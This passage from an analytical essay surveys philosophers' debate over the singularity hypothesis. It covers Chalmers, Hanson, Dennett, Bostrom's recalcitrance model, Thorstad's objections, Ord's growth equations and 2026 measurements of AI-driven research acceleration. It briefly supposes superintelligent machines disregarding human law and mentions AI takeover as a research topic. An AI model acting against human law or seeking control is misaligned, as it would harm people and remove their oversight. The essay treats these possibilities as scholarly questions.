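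Hanson complained that experts should not have needed the article. Summarising his commentary in *Chalmers Reply #2*, he wrote that Chalmers "didn't say much beyond what we should have already known". He argued from long-run growth. The human population doubled about every 100,000 years under foraging and about every 1,000 years under farming, and the world economy has doubled about every 15 years in the industrial era. The first change shortened the doubling time by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of about 67. Another change of that size would cut it to two or three months, and Hanson expected any such change to begin within a century or so. Average IQ scores in rich countries have also been rising by about three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect. He concluded that the continuation of past trends would produce superintelligence within a few centuries, with no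 need for Good's argument about machines designing machines.

Chalmers answered that Hanson had ignored how long this would take. At three points a decade, IQ rises by 90 points in 300 years. That might produce people at the level of AI+, but AI++ requires a far larger gap, like the one between a human and a mouse. Hanson had said that our civilisation is already about that far ahead of our ancestors of 100,000 years ago. Chalmers saw no reason to expect another such gain in a few hundred years, and said that Hanson gave no argument for such an enormous speed-up.

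This is a little unfair, because the two earlier jumps in the growth rate do provide an argument, though a weak one. There were only two jumps, and they concern the size of populations and economies. They don't imply that IQ scores would also start rising faster.

Hanson also thought that the dangers Chalmers described were ordinary conflicts between generations. Older people always worry that younger ones will push them aside or abandon their values, and he proposed handling machines the same way, with strongly enforced contracts for retirement and inheritance. Chalmers thought a difference in power set machines apart from younger generations. Far more capable machines might want little that humans could offer, and they might have little reason to respect human law.

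Hanson reports the neglect claim at the start of his commentary and does not contest it. He allows that a description as general as Chalmers's can bring important issues to a wider audience, which was one of Chalmers's stated aims. When Hanson refers to what "we" should already have known, he presumably means people like himself who had been arguing about the singularity since the 1990s, few of whom were philosophers.

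Damien Broderick, a novelist and critic, traced the idea through science fiction. Awret mentions John Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932), Robert Heinlein's essay "Where To?" (1952) and Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956). Chalmers replied that very few of the works Broderick discusses are about a singularity in his sense, and that most simply feature beings more intelligent than humans. He thought Campbell's story came closest, because its humans fight off aliens by building machines that design ever smarter machines. He found less of this than one might expect even in Vinge's fiction.

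The disagreement is partly about what "singularity" means. In a comment on lukeprog's post, another reader quotes Broderick's description of a series of technological advances, each taking off as the last one levels out, until nobody can form a reasoned expectation of what comes next. That is Chalmers's loose sense of "singularity", which covers more stories than a stricter sense would. Campbell's story shows that the idea of machines designing better machines appeared in print 27 years before Good's 1959 paper, but because the story is fiction, it does not affect Chalmers's claim about academics.

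### Whether the subject deserved more attention

Dennett and McDermott, by contrast, replied that people had better things to think about than the singularity, not that philosophers had been thinking about it all along. Their reply comes close to defending the neglect.

Dennett (2012), in *The mystery of David Chalmers*, praised the target article as "admirably forthright and clear" and then treated it as a mystery story whose real subject is Chalmers's view of consciousness. Chalmers called this a misreading. Dennett wrote little about the singularity itself. He called thinking about it "a singularly imprudent pastime" because it distracts us from a threat that has already arrived, our enslavement to the internet. His one concrete objection was that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be too human-centred. Chalmers answered that such a measure would still capture something humans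 care about. According to Chalmers, McDermott was more worried about environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war.

Chalmers replied that one topic can be more important than another without making the other unimportant. If there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, he argued, at least a hundred or so people should be thinking hard about it now. This would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions about the environment, as they were already doing. He admitted that the thinking might not improve the outcome, but said nobody could judge this without first doing a good deal of it.

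The reply works well against the idea that nobody should study the singularity. It also shows that Chalmers was asking for little, since a hundred people drawn from every discipline is a tiny fraction of the academic world. It works less well against Dennett's worry about distraction, because an alarming idea can take up a great deal of the world's attention however few people study it. In an essay for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Dennett listed Chalmers with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking among the "illustrious converts" who had made the singularity hard to treat as a joke, and complained again that the alarm distracted people from a more pressing problem.

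Replying to Dennett, Chalmers also apologised for not citing Dennett's 1978 story "Where Am I?", the only omission he admitted in the reply. In the story, surgeons separate Dennett's brain from his body and scientists make a computer duplicate of the brain. Chalmers said the story had influenced his discussion of uploading, and that he had taken it for granted as part of the common background. Philosophers had plainly not neglected uploading, but Dennett's story is about where a person is and what makes someone the same person, and it has no machines that design better machines.

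### Moravec and Bostrom

No critic seems to have cited Moravec or Bostrom as proof that Chalmers was wrong about neglect. Pigliucci named neither of them. In the symposium, Schmidhuber appealed to Vinge and to his own work, and Broderick to science fiction. Prinz did use Bostrom against Chalmers, but to dispute the forecast of a singularity rather than the claim of neglect. He drew on Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, and reasoned that if a singularity is likely, we are probably simulated already and our creators will probably destroy us before we can threaten them.

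Bostrom had perhaps the best grounds of any philosopher to object that the profession had not neglected the singularity, but the objection would have been awkward to make because Chalmers's article already cites him as an exception. He and Shulman wrote a commentary on a different question, which was what we can learn from the evolution of human intelligence about how hard it would be to build AI.

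## What philosophers have written since

A second collection of essays, *Singularity Hypotheses*, came out in 2012, the same year as the symposium. The philosophers Eric Steinhart and James Moor helped write its opening overview. The collection gave later writers a standard way to state a singularity hypothesis, as a claim that the growth of a particular quantity will accelerate and that this acceleration will lead to a break in human history.

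Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014, 16 years after his first paper on the subject. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, treats it and Chalmers's article as the two leading philosophical defences of the idea. According to Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Bostrom's argument rests on two quantities. "Optimization power" is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and "recalcitrance" is the effort that one unit of improvement costs. So

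rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

If recalcitrance is constant and machines supply effort in proportion to their own intelligence, growth is only exponential. Bostrom gets faster growth by supposing that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that it equals 1/*I* for a system of intelligence *I*. On his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures follow if people supply a constant effort, which alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, and if the machine matches that effort at the start (when *I* = 1) and adds more as it improves. Then

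d*I*/d*t* = *aI*(1 + *I*), where *a* = (ln 2)/18 per month,

and the system reaches intelligence *I* after 18 log₂(2*I*/(1 + *I*)) months. The formula gives 7.5 months for *I* = 2 and just under 18 months for *I* = 1,000. As in Solomonoff's equations of 1985, the squared term produces the infinity.

Imprint Academic published the symposium as a book in 2016, edited by Awret. An online index of philosophy lists 70 works that cite this edition of Chalmers's article, but some are on other subjects. Of the four that the index displays first, only Thorstad's is mainly about the singularity. The others are about tiny chances of enormous value, the agency of groups, and wisdom in learning machines. Pigliucci, who had attacked the talk in 2009, returned to Chalmers's themes in 2014 with a chapter on uploading.

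### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Most sceptics had either denied that machines would reach human-level intelligence or doubted that "general intelligence" means anything definite. Thorstad sets both objections aside for the sake of argument and attacks the assumption that machine intelligence would grow quickly and keep growing quickly. His article, published in the mainstream journal *Philosophical Studies*, gives five reasons for doubt.

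He starts by arguing that sustained explosive growth is rare, so anyone who predicts it needs strong evidence, and showing that it is physically possible is not enough.

Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find once people have found the easy ones, like fish in a pond. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteen-fold increase in research effort. He thinks the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so it would slow machine researchers too.

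A single bottleneck can also limit the speed of a whole process. Suppose nine-tenths of a process can run *s* times faster and the rest can't speed up at all. The whole process then runs 1/(0.1 + 0.9/*s*) times faster, which is always less than 10. Physical limits are another obstacle. Chips overheat, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

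Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reserve modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

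This evidence depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go players are usually compared by Elo rating, on which every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about ten. A steady rise in points is therefore an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose a better measure of intelligence, but the difficulty affects both sides, because without an agreed unit nobody can say whether intelligence grows linearly or exponentially. Pigliucci had raised this problem in 2009.

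Thorstad also argues against a somewhat stronger claim than the one Chalmers reached. He says that exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion, because even a quantity that doubles every two years needs 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Chalmers had allowed decades for each step beyond human-level AI, so 20 years would be quick by his standard.

### The proportionality thesis

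The part of the article most relevant to Chalmers is about his proportionality thesis, which links gains in intelligence to gains in design ability. In a brief defense of the thesis, Chalmers said that a 10% gain in capacity would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10% in the next generation. He also argued that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance".

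Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the thesis would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. He also accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad says many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could restate the thesis purely in terms of design ability, but then the example fails because Turing's machines may have had no ability to design anything. It also isn't obvious that Turing's advantage over an average person was small.

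The objection is good. It removes Chalmers's only historical example, though it doesn't show that the thesis is false. It is also the kind of close examination of the thesis that Chalmers had found lacking in the symposium.

Thorstad is equally critical of Bostrom, who inferred that recalcitrance was falling because hardware capacity had doubled every 18 months under what he took to be roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort rose eighteen-fold and that hardware capacity is not intelligence. If he is right on both counts, recalcitrance has been rising, and Bostrom's equation no longer yields even exponential growth.

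### Replies and newer models

Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and a co-author answered the philosophical critics in a paper, which the co-author introduced in a forum post titled *rebooting the singularity*. They distinguish strong and weak versions of the singularity hypothesis, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. A talk abstract, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, takes a similar position, calling the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but saying that self-improvement could still quickly change what AI systems can do. The abstract also says that the idea has "recently come under sustained criticism by academic philosophers", which was not true in 2009.

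Davidson and the co-author also offer a mathematical model. The standard mathematics for this debate comes from economics, and the philosopher Toby Ord explains it clearly. In the version that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*).

Here *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. If *λ* is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because they duplicate one another's work. A positive *β* means that ideas get harder to find, which is Thorstad's fishing problem. With a fixed number of researchers, growth is then slower than exponential.

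Suppose that AI systems do the research and that *A* measures how efficiently they use computing power. With a fixed stock of computers, *C*, the effective number of researchers is *L* = *CA*, and the exponent on *A* becomes 1 + *λ* − *β*. If *λ* is 0.8 and *β* is 0.5, the exponent is 1.3, and *A* grows to infinity in a finite time. If *β* is 1, the exponent is 0.8, and *A* grows more slowly than exponentially. So an explosion could still happen even if Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, provided the supply of researchers grows fast enough to compensate.

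Much then depends on whether extra copies of an AI researcher are as useful as extra people. A commenter on the forum post doubted it, because identical copies would share the same blind spots. The co-author replied that copies of an imaginary engineer, Ava, could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for weaker candidates. The commenter accepted this for a few copies but expected diminishing returns after that. Another reader found mistakes in the paper's estimates of how much research effort improves software. The corrected 90% range for one estimate ran from 0.82 to 2.42, and an explosion needs a value above 1, so that estimate doesn't settle whether one would happen.

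Economists usually model growth as either at most exponential or reaching infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that there are cases in between, which complicates the argument for both sides. Under the equation d*A*/d*t* = *A* ln *A*, for example, a system that starts at 2 reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, yet it remains finite at every date. To reach infinity at a finite date, successive cycles of improvement must take less and less time, approaching zero, as they do in Yudkowsky's four-year sum from 1996. If every generation of machines took a year to design and train, growth would not reach infinity at any finite date, however large the improvements were.

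Ord also points out that a model of efficiency describes more labour, and says that "actually modelling an intelligence explosion" remains an important gap. Chalmers tried to fill a similar gap with the proportionality thesis. Ord calls the older mathematical work by Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil "little-known", although Solomonoff had used the same substitution of machines for researchers in 1985.

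Other philosophers have moved on to the consequences of a singularity. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, discuss problems ranging from AI takeover to the governance of space, and ask which of them people could leave to a superintelligence. Forethought published their paper itself, and Ord works at a centre for AI governance, so part of this discussion still takes place outside philosophy departments and journals. But the subject is now ordinary enough that a survey of the field, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives it its own section. The survey's conclusion is close to Chalmers's reply to Dennett, that such a large risk deserves discussion even if it is very unlikely.

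### Is the attention misplaced?

Dennett never accepted that reply. In his 2015 essay he compared the singularity to an urban legend, a story with just enough scientific plausibility to be repeated. He thought the real danger was that people would hand over control to machines that can't think. Each decision to rely on a machine makes sense by itself. Nobody does long arithmetic by hand when a calculator is available, and a doctor who overrules a more reliable diagnostic program risks a malpractice suit. But people overestimate how much such machines understand, and they lose skills they no longer practise. Dennett warned that a society in this position could collapse within days if the internet failed.

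Chalmers and Dennett debated superintelligence before more than 1,200 people in Brooklyn in March 2019. According to the transcript, *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman 2019), Chalmers said that superintelligence was possible and would not arrive within fifty years, "but we do have to think about it". Dennett agreed that it was possible, but thought building it would be as foolish as building a bridge across the Atlantic, which is also possible. He wanted intelligent tools that leave decisions to people. Chalmers doubted that people would stop there. He gave the example of navigation software, which at first only suggested routes, before some cars began to follow them on their own. He expected armies and financial firms to have much stronger reasons to let machines act alone.

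Dennett's worry about dependence has, if anything, become more pressing as people give AI systems more to do. His description of those systems as "basically clueless" now fits them less well. The two dangers may also compete for attention less than he thought, since people who let machines take over designing machines would be giving up control in just the way he feared.

Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar, makes a more hostile case in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025). He calls the assumptions behind the singularity unsubstantiated and sees the study of extinction risks as a mixture of philosophy, science fiction and the interests of technology companies. He also says that Bostrom never explains how a superintelligence would come about. That is wrong. Thorstad examines five reasons that Bostrom gives for expecting rapid improvement, and finds them all weak.

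### AI researchers now measure it

Chalmers said that AI researchers had neglected the singularity too, but they have clearly paid it more attention since. Thorstad cites several surveys that asked them when to expect human-level AI. In one, the median answer from the most-cited researchers was a 50% chance by 2050. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that in September 2026 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. A month later Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting that the singularity was in its early stages, in a speech reproduced in *Import AI 477* (Clark 2026).

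Laboratories and outside evaluators have also begun to measure how much AI speeds up the making of better AI. The independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimated speedup ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

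OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) discusses a similar topic for OpenAI's own researchers. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's AI agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the harder programming tasks for running finished models.

These measurements come closer than Turing's example to a test of the proportionality thesis, because they concern machines that help design their successors. But Thorstad's objection to that example still applies to them. A doubled pace in 2026 is also a single data point, and the thesis is about many generations.

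### Did Chalmers cause the change?

The symposium and the 2016 book would not exist without Chalmers's article. There are at least two other explanations for most of the later work, and either could account for the growth even if he had never written on the subject.

Bostrom's book may also have drawn philosophers to the singularity. Thorstad names Bostrom and Yudkowsky as the source of the best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity, and one of its premises is an intelligence explosion. He says the idea of an intelligence explosion helped move charitable giving towards preventing such disasters, and he lists a dozen or so institutes whose discussions of AI risk it has influenced. A philosopher could have come to the subject through one of these institutes without reading Chalmers.

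The other is progress in AI. John Brockman, the literary agent who moderated the Brooklyn debate, said he had lost interest in AI in the 1980s and returned to it because of AlphaGo, the program that learned to play Go better than any human. He organised a dinner with one of its creators in 2016, then a conference, then a book, which was the subject of the debate. Large language models probably had the same effect on many philosophers. This explanation fits the timing better than Chalmers's influence does, since close criticism of his central premise came 14 years after his article, when such models were already in wide use.

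The later growth can't show how little philosophers had written before 2009 either, because a literature can grow quickly from a small or a moderate base. The work that later authors chose to answer is better evidence. Thorstad chose two philosophical defences of the singularity, one from 2010 and one from 2014. The earlier advocates he names are Good, Solomonoff, Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, none of them a professional philosopher, although Chalmers called Good a "philosopher and statistician" in 2019. Thorstad was looking for the leading arguments, not the earliest, so he may have passed over minor work, but he would have had good reason to answer any substantial defence that a philosopher had published before 2009.
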